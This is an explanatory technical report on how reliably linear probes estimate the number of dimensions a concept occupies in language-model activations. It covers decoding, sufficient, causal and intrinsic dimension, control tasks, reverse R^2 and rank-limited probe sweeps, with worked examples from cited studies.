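# How reliably linear probes estimate the dimensionality of representations in language models

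## What a linear probe measures and what dimensionality can mean

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal activations of a trained, frozen neural network to predict a label. In a language model, the label might be a word's part of speech, the year a song came out, or the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. Many researchers also use probes to estimate how many dimensions of the model's internal space a concept takes up, but their estimates vary widely. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, for a single protected attribute such as gender, some procedures stop after removing one direction, while the inventors of another described subspaces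 of "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Much of this variation arises because researchers use the word "dimension" for at least seven different quantities.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a correction $r(x)$ from its input $x$ and adds it to $x$. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation vector, or hidden state. The number of entries in that vector is the hidden width, written $d$. It is 768 in the base version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and commonly 4,096 in open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

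Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes on image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. To train a probe on a language model, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and saves the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, without changing the model's weights. For $K$ possible labels, the probe computes $K$ scores, $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times d$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. When the label is a number, such as a year, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

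Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is the simplest score. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; random guessing gives 0.5. For numerical labels, the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

A probe's scores on its training examples mean little, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples can fit random labels. So researchers fit the probe on a training set, make choices such as the layer on a validation set, and report the score on a separate test set. What they hold out also matters, because a probe can score well just by recognising a name it saw in training. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, predicted the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects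 on the celestial sphere from the activations of seven models, using 25 prompts per object. They tested the fit on each object with every prompt about that object left out of the training data. The probes still predicted positions in six of the seven models, with $R^2$ as high as 0.65 to 0.85.

A control task has the same form as the real task but arbitrary labels, so a good score on it shows what the probe can learn by itself. This guards against crediting the representation with what the probe learned. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) tested probes on naming the grammatical relation between two words, and used a control that gave each pair of words one of 45 tags at random.

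### Subspaces, rank and covariance

A model with a hidden width of 3 is small enough to picture. An activation vector is then a point in a room, with two coordinates for its position on the floor and one for its height. Suppose the model stores the time of day on the floor, as on a 24-hour dial: midnight at (1, 0), six in the morning at (0, 1), noon at (−1, 0), six in the evening at (0, −1), and the other hours evenly spaced around the circle. Height stands for something unrelated, say the formality of the text. The activation is

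$$x = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ n)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle on the dial and $n$ the formality.

A direction is a vector of length one, and the dot product $w \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction $w$. A linear subspace is every point that can be reached from the origin by adding multiples of a few chosen vectors. One vector gives a line, and two that are not parallel give a plane, such as the floor of the room. Projecting onto the floor removes the height, turning (0, 1, 5) into (0, 1, 0). The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space its outputs fill, so the matrix for this projection has rank 2. The rank of an edit to the activations is the number of independent directions it alters. Projecting onto the floor changes only the height, so as an edit it has rank 1.

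The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. If times are spread evenly over the day, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ each have variance 1/2. Their covariance is zero, even though each determines the other up to sign, because covariance measures only linear dependence. The matrix's eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions, and principal component analysis (PCA) ranks these variances from largest to smallest.

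A concept subspace is a linear subspace proposed to represent a concept. An estimator is a procedure that takes activations and returns such a subspace, or a number of dimensions. *MAxBench* (2026) says a concept's representation should ideally be complete, holding all the information about the concept, and exclusive, holding nothing else. Two scores test completeness. Retention is how well a probe predicts the label from the part of the activations inside the subspace, and leakage is how well a probe predicts it from the part outside. In the room example, the floor has perfect retention for the time of day and no leakage.

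### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes seem like the right tool because of the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that a linear probe can recover a concept from the activations. In its strong form, it is that the concept occupies a direction or a small subspace, so changing the concept means moving within it.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes much the same distinction between "linear accessibility" and "linear representation". Linear accessibility requires a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is within a small error of the concept's value. Linear representation requires the activation to be a sum of representation vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by that concept's value. A probe can work perfectly even when its weights point in a different direction from the concept's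 representation vector. For example, if a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probe vector that recovers "cat" with no interference from "happy" is (1, −1).

The labels "weak" and "strong" have no standard meaning. Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* called the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, but its two forms differ from the ones in this report. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), Smith's weak form was that some features are linear directions, and the strong form was that all of them are. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses "weak" for a third idea, that concept vectors are only nearly perpendicular to one another.

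A linear concept may not have to be one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition from the same group had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. Olah considered the second claim much deeper, and it allows a concept to fill a plane.

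In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week and the months of the year lie in calendar order around circles. They did not count a two-dimensional pattern as a two-dimensional feature if a rotation could split it into two independent one-dimensional features. Latitude and longitude may split this way, but no rotation splits a circle.

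In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for anything Llama 3.1 8B represents between neighbouring days, and concluded that weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. The dial in the imaginary room is continuous by construction, so it is the better example for definitions.

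### Seven quantities called dimension

**Decoding dimension** is the smallest number of dimensions from which a stated kind of probe predicts the label within a stated tolerance of its best score. Hernandez and Andreas look for the smallest $k$ for which some projection $\Pi_k$ onto $k$ dimensions satisfies

$$S(g(R), f(W)) - S(g'(\Pi_k R), f(W)) \le \alpha$$

Here $R$ holds the activations, $f(W)$ holds the labels, $g$ is the best probe with the full width, $g'$ is the best probe with less than the full width, $S$ is held-out accuracy, and the tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.05. The practice is older than the name "probe". Alain and Bengio describe work from 2011 in which Montavon and colleagues kept only the leading components of a layer and found that deeper layers needed fewer of them for good classification.

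A linear probe with one output computes one weighted sum, so its decoding dimension is 1 for any yes-or-no label it can predict, whatever the model or its geometry. With $K$ classes, softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the decoding dimension is at most $K - 1$. Hernandez and Andreas avoided this limit by placing a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, after the projection.

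**Sufficient dimension** is the smallest number of linear coordinates that preserve all the information the activations contain about the label. Its definition does not involve a probe. Jin and colleagues state it as the smallest $r$ for which some $d \times r$ matrix $B$ makes the label independent of the activation $X$ once $XB$ is known.

**Guarding rank** is the smallest rank of a linear edit after which a stated class of probes can no longer predict the label. **Erasure count** is the number of rounds of removal before a newly trained probe fails. In each round, a researcher trains a probe on what is left of the representation and removes the probe's direction. Jin and colleagues prove that the erasure count can change even when the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank do not.

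For the dial, the values of these four quantities depend on how the researcher encodes the label. The values in the table hold if times are evenly spread and formality is independent of time. A flexible probe is one that can learn any function of its inputs.

| Quantity | Position on the dial, as two numbers | Hours since midnight, as one number | Morning or afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding dimension, linear probe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
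| Decoding dimension, flexible probe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sufficient dimension | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Guarding rank against linear probes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank against all probes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Erasure count, linear probe | 1 round (2 directions) | 1 round | 1 round |

In the middle column, a linear regression for hours since midnight puts all its weight on $\sin\theta$ and reaches an $R^2$ of $6/\pi^2$, about 0.61. No linear probe can do better, because the label jumps from 24 back to 0 at midnight and the circle does not. The linear probe needs only one dimension to reach this score, so its decoding dimension is 1, even though the score is poor. A flexible probe can recover the time exactly from both floor coordinates, but not from one, because almost every value of a single coordinate matches two possible times. The probes also differ under removal. After the $\sin\theta$ direction is deleted,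 no linear probe can predict the hour, but a flexible probe can still tell noon from midnight.

**Causal dimension** is the smallest number of dimensions that must be replaced to change the model's behaviour as the concept predicts. To measure it, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of one activation into the other, and observes the output. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe supports the claim that a concept is linearly decodable, but not the separate claim that the model uses it. If later layers use the dial only to choose between "a.m." and "p.m.", replacing $\sin\theta$ is enough and the causal dimension is 1. If those layers compute the time five hours from now, they need both coordinates.

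The remaining two quantities need no label. The **participation ratio** is a soft count of the directions that carry variance, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) do in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With formality held fixed, the eigenvalues on the dial are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the ratio is 2. Let formality vary with variance 1/2 and it rises to 3. Raise that variance to 4 and it falls to about 1.5, because one direction now dominates. The time of day has not changed at all in the process. (Estimates from small samples add a bias of their own.)

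**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe a possibly curved cloud of activations. The dial has intrinsic dimension 1 because a single angle fixes the position, although the circle spans two linear dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) makes the general point that a curve or loop can bend through more dimensions than its intrinsic one. If formality also varies, the cloud becomes the surface of a cylinder, which has intrinsic dimension 2.

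The gap between these numbers can be wider in a real model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line to break lines at a fixed width. When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which on its own could have suggested that the model stores the count along one line. Swapping in the average for a different count, within those six dimensions only, was enough to change where the model broke the line. So the linear probe uses one dimension, the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, and the causal dimension is at most six. The figure of six depends partly on the 95% cut-off.

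### Why the number matters

A monitor is a detector that checks a model's activations for a concept while the model runs. Engineers who build one have to decide how many directions it should track. If a monitor for the time of day tracks only $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the time as an angle on a 24-hour clock, it separates morning from afternoon well but gives identical readings for 3 a.m. and 9 a.m.

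An edit that removes too few dimensions leaves some of the concept in place, while removing too many is likely to damage other concepts. This is because models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues caution against assuming that a subspace found by PCA belongs to a single concept. The shape of the representation also matters. If times of day lie on a circle, pushing an activation in a straight line from noon to midnight takes it through the centre, which corresponds to no time at all. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving activations along a fitted surface instead. On a surface with two coordinates, steering along one had little effect on the other.

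The claim that larger models represent a concept more compactly also rests on these numbers, and larger models usually have a larger hidden width. Suppose a concept takes 8 dimensions in a model of width 768 and 16 in a model of width 4,096. The count doubles, but the share of the available dimensions falls from about 1% to 0.4%. The larger model is more compact only in terms of that share, and the comparison is valid only if the same quantity was measured in both models, with the same kind of probe and the same tolerance.

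## What theory says a successful probe implies

The number of directions a linear probe uses has an upper limit that depends only on the labels. A probe can also succeed on an untrained network if the network is wide enough. The number of dimensions that gives the best probe changes with the amount of data available.

### The limit set by the labels

As the previous section noted, a linear classifier with $K$ classes depends on at most $K-1$ directions. This holds however many directions the model devotes to the concept. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, give a short proof. The probe assigns class $j$ the score $s_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$ and predicts the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter. It is enough to compare each class with the last one:

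$$s_j - s_K = (w_j - w_K)\cdot h + (b_j - b_K), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K-1$$

The $K-1$ vectors $w_j - w_K$ span a subspace of at most $K-1$ dimensions. Projecting the activation $h$ onto that subspace removes only the component perpendicular to these vectors, so the logit differences, the softmax probabilities and the prediction stay the same.

A linear probe with two classes depends on its weight vectors only through their difference, $w_1 - w_2$, so it always returns a single direction. One model might store the label in one coordinate, while another repeats it in fifty coordinates with independent noise in each. The probe still returns one direction for the second model, because it averages the fifty copies.

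Hoang and colleagues used probes to find where in a long prompt the answer to a question was. One task had 11 possible positions and the other had 7, so the probes used at most 10 and 6 directions, in activations with at least 1,024 coordinates. The team also computed effective rank, another soft count of the directions that carry variation. By the final layer, effective rank had fallen to 10.0% of its peak in Mamba2 and 11.7% in Mamba2Attn, both models with 2.7 billion parameters. Yet the probes were right 55.1% of the time on Mamba2 and 90.8% on Mamba2Attn. There is little reason to expect the two measures to agree, because effective rank describes variation among tokens within one prompt, while the probe separates one prompt from another.

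Statisticians had already run into this limit in sufficient dimension reduction, a family of methods for finding the directions that the sufficient dimension counts. One of these methods, sliced inverse regression, averages the data within each class and keeps the directions in which the averages differ. $K$ averages can differ in at most $K-1$ directions. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) points out that the method's estimate for a two-class label is therefore always 1, which makes classification less accurate. The data may need more directions than the method can find.

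This can happen in the imaginary room from the previous section, where the time of day lies on a circle on the floor. If the label is "yes" from midnight to six in the morning and from noon to six in the evening, and "no" at all other times, working it out takes both floor coordinates, so the sufficient dimension is 2. But the "yes" times and the "no" times both have their average position at the centre of the circle, so sliced inverse regression finds no direction, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data ends up with weights of zero. With limited data, the probe returns one direction, which reflects only noise. As Lee and colleagues stress, the failure of a linear probe does not show that the information is absent.

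The limit also depends on how a researcher codes the label. For songs released from 1950 to 2020, a regression on the year as a single number gives one direction, and so does a classifier for "before or after 1985". A classifier for seven decades can use up to six directions, and one with a class for each year can use up to 70.

Modell avoids this choice by using the Manifold Probe, a method that finds the coding itself. It searches for functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict. It fits each function and its probe weights at the same time, and requires each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Modell applied it to the activations of Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books. The first five functions, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

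### Why a probe can succeed on a random network

Kutluozen and colleagues show that a good probe score may say little about what a network has learned. Their argument uses random features, which are simple nonlinear functions with randomly drawn settings. Suppose the quantity to predict, $z(x)$, equals an average over all the possible random functions $\psi_\omega$, each multiplied by its own weight $\beta(\omega)$:

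$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

A random network of width $d$ computes $d$ of these functions. A linear probe can multiply each one by its weight and take the average:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This is like estimating the average opinion in a country from a poll of $d$ people. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Suppose there are $k$ quantities to predict, no function is ever larger than $B$, and the root-mean-square weight is at most $C$. Then a width of

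$$d \ge \frac{k\,B^2 C^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta}$$

is enough to keep the total squared error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two quantities, with $B$ and $C$ both equal to 1, an error of 0.01 and a 95% probability, that is a width of 4,000. The requirement is a cautious one, and a smaller width is often enough. Quantities that depend on the input in a complicated way have a larger $C$ and need wider networks. The theorem also guarantees only that good probe weights exist. Finding them still takes enough labelled examples.

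The number of directions a linear probe uses doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, because the probe uses two directions to predict two unrelated quantities in either case. To check whether the probe's success depends on training, it is useful to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, such as BERT with random weights.

### Predicting the activations from the labels

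Kutluozen and colleagues propose another check, which is to run the regression backwards. An ordinary or "forward" probe predicts the labels $z$ from the activations $h$. Reverse $R^2$ measures how well a linear function of the labels predicts the activations:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}$$

Reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the labels explains. Suppose a network stores two labels perfectly in two coordinates with variance 1, and has 1,022 other coordinates with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the labels. Forward $R^2$, which measures how well a linear probe predicts the labels from the activations, is 1, but reverse $R^2$ is only 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

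Reverse $R^2$ has a ceiling that is usually below 1. If the labels vary in $r$ independent directions, a linear function of them can fill at most $r$ dimensions of activation space. No $r$-dimensional subspace holds more variance than the top $r$ principal components, so the ceiling is the share of variance in those components:

$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

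The table gives the score and its ceiling for three cases of the room example, with formality independent of the time of day.

| Label and setting | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Ceiling | Reverse $R^2$ ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the dial, formality has variance 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Position on the dial, formality has variance 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Hours since midnight, formality fixed | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

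The time of day is stored in the same way in all three rows. In the second row, the score is low because formality varies so much more than the time. In the third row, the activations encode only the time, and do so perfectly, but the score is still only 0.30 because the time lies on a circle, which a linear function of the hour can't trace. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that a quantity a model encodes faithfully along a curve also gets a low score.

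They first tested the measure in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew two latents (hidden quantities) at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed, random cosine functions. A small neural network then turned the results into between 4 and 1,024 features. They left some of these networks at their random starting weights and trained others, together with a linear readout, to output the two latents, either with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

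Once the random networks were about 100 features wide, probes could recover the latents from them almost perfectly, so forward $R^2$ no longer separated random networks from trained ones. Reverse $R^2$ still separated them, levelling off near 0.2 for the random networks. At a width of 1,024, the trained networks had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, although forward $R^2$ was 1.000 for both. Plots of the features showed the square of latents as a flat plane in the network with weight decay and as a saddle in the random network. The probe does not use the directions in which the saddle bends. According to the team, weight decay has this effect because reading a latent from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so a penalty on large weights pushes the latents into the directions with the most variance.

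In a repeat of the experiment, the networks without weight decay scored 0.786 against a ceiling of 0.797. The latents accounted for nearly all the variance in the top two components, and the score fell short of 1 because about a fifth of the variance lay in other components. In the random network, the top two components held only about 25% of the variance, so a score of 0.2 was also most of the possible maximum. Dividing by the ceiling would hide much of the difference between the random and trained networks, so the raw score is a better guide to how far the labels dominate the activations.

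The real models in the study are all vision models. The team probed one of them, DINOv3-B/16, which has a width of 768, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The average forward $R^2$ was 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 after the team tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, so random features don't account for all of the trained model's success at this width. Reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169, which means the positions became easier to predict but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

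A low reverse $R^2$ is not necessarily a defect, since a general-purpose model has many other things to represent. Curves are a more serious problem for using the measure on language models. Modell's results suggest that Llama 2 stores release years along a curve, and a reverse regression on the year alone would capture only the part of that curve that is linear in the year. Adding other functions of the year as labels would capture more of it, but the score would then depend on which functions the researcher chose. Kutluozen and colleagues had this problem with standard image benchmarks, where the label encoding determined whether the trained or the random network scored higher in two of six pairings of a model with a benchmark.

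### The best number of components depends on the data

One way around the $K-1$ limit is to train probes on the top $m$ principal components and report the $m$ that predicts best. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues worked out what this best $m$ depends on in *Optimal Representation Size* (2026). In their mathematical model, PCA on $n_u$ unlabelled examples selects $m$ out of $p$ directions. A linear regression then learns the task from $n_l$ separate labelled examples. The inputs vary more along one direction than along all the others, and the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

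Using more components usually lets the regression capture more of the signal, but it also means estimating more weights from the same noisy examples. The resulting error in the weights is the noise variance multiplied by

$$\frac{\min(m/n_l,\ 1)}{\lvert m/n_l - 1\rvert}$$

With 1,000 labelled examples, this factor is 0.11 for 100 components, 1 for 500 and 9 for 900. It grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1,000, where the regression has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Above 1,000 it falls again. The noise includes any signal in the discarded components that the regression can't reconstruct from the ones it keeps.

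The best $m$ therefore depends on both sample sizes:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, PCA can't reliably find the important direction, so it is best to keep nearly all the components.
- With many unlabelled but few labelled examples, it is best to keep only a few.
- With many labelled examples, it is again best to keep nearly all of them.

When unlabelled data are unlimited, the boundary between the last two cases has a simple form. Discarding a few components stops helping once

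$$n_l > p\left(1 + \frac{1}{S\,(1 - r^2)}\right)$$

where $S$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the task's weight vector and the high-variance direction. Take $p = 500$ and $r^2 = 0.5$. If $S$ is 1, the boundary is at 1,500 labelled examples, and if $S$ is 9, it is at about 611. With 1,000 labelled examples, a researcher would do better to discard some components in the noisier case and to keep them all in the cleaner one, even though the inputs have exactly the same geometry.

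Njaradi and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They used the version with 70 million parameters and a width of 512, and computed principal components from its activations on up to 102,400 passages of its pretraining text. The task, SST-2, was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For ten saved copies of the model, they trained probes on 100 to 67,349 labelled sentences and chose the $m$ with the highest accuracy on 872 others.

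With 2,000 labelled sentences, the copies trained for longer did best with fewer components. With all 67,349, accuracy kept rising with the number of components, up to the full width. With 100, the best number of components was high again, though it varied more from run to run. This pattern matches the theory only roughly. The number of training steps was a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data, and the pretraining passages differed from the review sentences in content and length.

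A further experiment is more informative about dimension estimates because it kept the activations the same and replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. It covered nine language tasks and two sizes of Pythia. The table shows the best number of components for five of the tasks, averaged over checkpoints, training-set sizes and repeated runs. The larger model has a width of 1,024.

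| Task | 70M, original labels | 70M, 80% redrawn | 410M, original labels | 410M, 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 432 | 306 | 839 | 507 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 327 | 154 | 602 | 253 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 276 | 117 | 585 | 191 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 14 | 14 | 61 | 22 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 12 | 37 | 9 | 49 |

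For sentiment, the best number fell by more than half in both models, although the activations were identical. Averaged over all nine tasks, it fell by 40% in the smaller model and 51% in the larger one. It rose for WNLI, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to the task's small training set of 634 examples and its unusual validation set. The task also matters, since STS-B has fewer training examples than CoLA but a far higher best number.

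The figure of 327 for sentiment is compatible with the $K-1$ limit, under which a probe with two classes depends on only one direction. PCA ignores the label when it ranks components, so the one direction that separates positive from negative reviews can be spread over hundreds of them. The same thing happens in the imaginary room when formality has a variance of 4. The first principal component is then formality, so a probe needs all three components to recover the position on the dial, even though that position takes up only two dimensions.

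The best-performing number of dimensions also depends on the probe's settings. In the mathematical model, a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, narrows the range of sample sizes in which discarding components helps. The best-performing number therefore partly reflects the size and quality of the labelled dataset. If one language model's number comes from 2,000 labelled sentences and another's from 60,000, the two could differ even if both models represented the concept in the same way.

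## Accuracy against the number of dimensions a probe may use

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so the number of components a probe needs depends partly on where the concept falls in that ranking. A rank-limited probe learns its directions from the labels instead. A researcher trains one such probe for each number of dimensions $k$ and looks for the value beyond which extra dimensions add little accuracy. That value is an estimate of the decoding dimension.

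### The structural probe

An early version of the method came from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, who asked whether language models represent the grammar of whole sentences. Linguists draw that grammar as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root hangs from another word. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe is a single $k \times d$ matrix $B$, trained so that squared distances between the transformed activations match distances in the tree:

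$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on two sizes of BERT and on ELMo, a 2018 model built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. With no limit on $k$, the probe recovered 77.0% of the links from ELMo and 82.5% from the larger BERT, compared with 59.8% from a version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers. When they limited $k$, accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions in all three models, whose representations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

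Part of that number may come from the trees. A probe needs $n-1$ dimensions to match the distances in a tree of $n$ words exactly, because every link has to point at right angles to all the others. An exact match for a 30-word sentence therefore takes 29 dimensions in any model, though a rough match takes fewer. *H-Probes* (2026) uses a similar distance probe on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and projects to 5 dimensions by default. The researchers chose that setting, so it is not an estimate of how many dimensions the trees occupy.

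### How the sweep works

For an ordinary label, such as part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. Save the activations $h$ and their labels, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Pick a value of $k$, and set up a $k \times d$ projection matrix $\Pi$ followed by a probe $g$ that receives only $\Pi h$.
3. Train $\Pi$ and $g$ together, so that the labels determine which $k$ directions the projection keeps.
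4. Measure the accuracy on held-out examples.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$, up to the full width.
6. Report the smallest $k$ whose accuracy is within the tolerance of the best.

Researchers have to try the values of $k$ one by one because rank is a whole number, which gradient descent cannot optimize directly. They should choose $k$ on the validation set, as they do the layer. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) describes doing this in a sweep over principal components, with 4,000 examples for fitting and 1,000 for choosing the rank.

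Because of the $K-1$ limit, a sweep with a linear $g$ can only return 1 for a yes-or-no label. With 45 classes it can return at most 44, and it may return a much lower number. On the imaginary 24-hour dial, for example, two dimensions are enough for 24 classes, because a probe can give each hour a weight vector that points at that hour's position, so the nearest hour gets the highest score.

### Grammar in ELMo and BERT

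Hernandez and Andreas ran the first systematic study of linguistic concepts that varied the number of dimensions a probe could use. They used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text, for three tasks: giving a word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun"; naming the relation between two linked words, from 45 options; and finding the word that a given word depends on. They took activations from three layers of ELMo and five of BERT, counting the initial word vectors as layer 0.

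Their $g$ was a multilayer probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. They tried every $k$ from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on, with a tolerance of 0.05. They trained one probe per setting, because early trials had given similar dimensions from run to run. The table shows the range over the eight layers for each task and for its control task.

| Task | Accuracy | Dimensions | Control accuracy | Control dimensions |
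|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.81–0.93 | 4–10 | 0.68–0.95 | 26–256 |
| Dependency label | 0.83–0.93 | 3–6 | 0.20–0.55 | 24–512 |
| Dependency edge | 0.37–0.84 | 11–21 | 0.65–0.82 | 7–23 |

On the first two tasks, the real labels needed far fewer dimensions than the arbitrary ones. This suggests that the low numbers are specific to the grammar and don't just reflect activations that vary in few directions. On the third task, however, the arbitrary labels needed fewer dimensions than the real ones in all five BERT layers. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control was too easy because its labels follow only three rules (a word attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word).

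They also ran the sweep on a BERT with random weights. Part of speech at layer 1 took 14 dimensions instead of 5, at lower accuracy. For dependency edges, the number fell from 18 at layer 0 to 6 at layer 12, but accuracy also fell, from 0.52 to 0.36, so the drop in dimensions isn't evidence of compression. In some layers, dependency labels took only 3 dimensions, with an accuracy of 0.12. A probe that performs poorly with every dimension available doesn't need many to match that accuracy, so a decoding dimension means little unless the accuracy is also known.

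Hernandez and Andreas searched the part-of-speech subspace of the trained models for smaller subspaces that distinguish only the kinds of verb or only the kinds of noun. They found such subspaces in many layers, with roughly half as many dimensions as the larger subspace, but found no noun subspace in BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4.

Finally, they tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. They removed either a three-dimensional verb subspace or a four-dimensional noun subspace from its last layer, and had it fill gaps in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Without the verb subspace, BERT became worse at choosing a verb form that agreed with the subject, but its choice of nouns hardly changed. Without the noun subspace, the reverse happened. Removing the verb subspace had little effect on whether BERT predicted a verb in the verb's place, as the total probability it gave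 to verbs there fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. These few dimensions therefore affect BERT's predictions, but the experiment doesn't establish that three or four is the smallest number that does.

### What control tasks measure

The part-of-speech and edge controls come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part of speech, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Rental" might always count as a verb, for instance. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and on words it hasn't seen in training it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

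| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no added rank limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the unrestricted linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control, so nearly all of its extra capacity is used for memorising. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. A rank limit therefore restricts the probe's ability to memorise as well as measuring the representation. This supports Hernandez and Andreas's low dimensionality estimates for part of speech, because a probe limited to five dimensions has little capacity to distinguish thousands of words.

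Memorising can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe tag them. A difference in decoding dimension between two layers could have the same cause.

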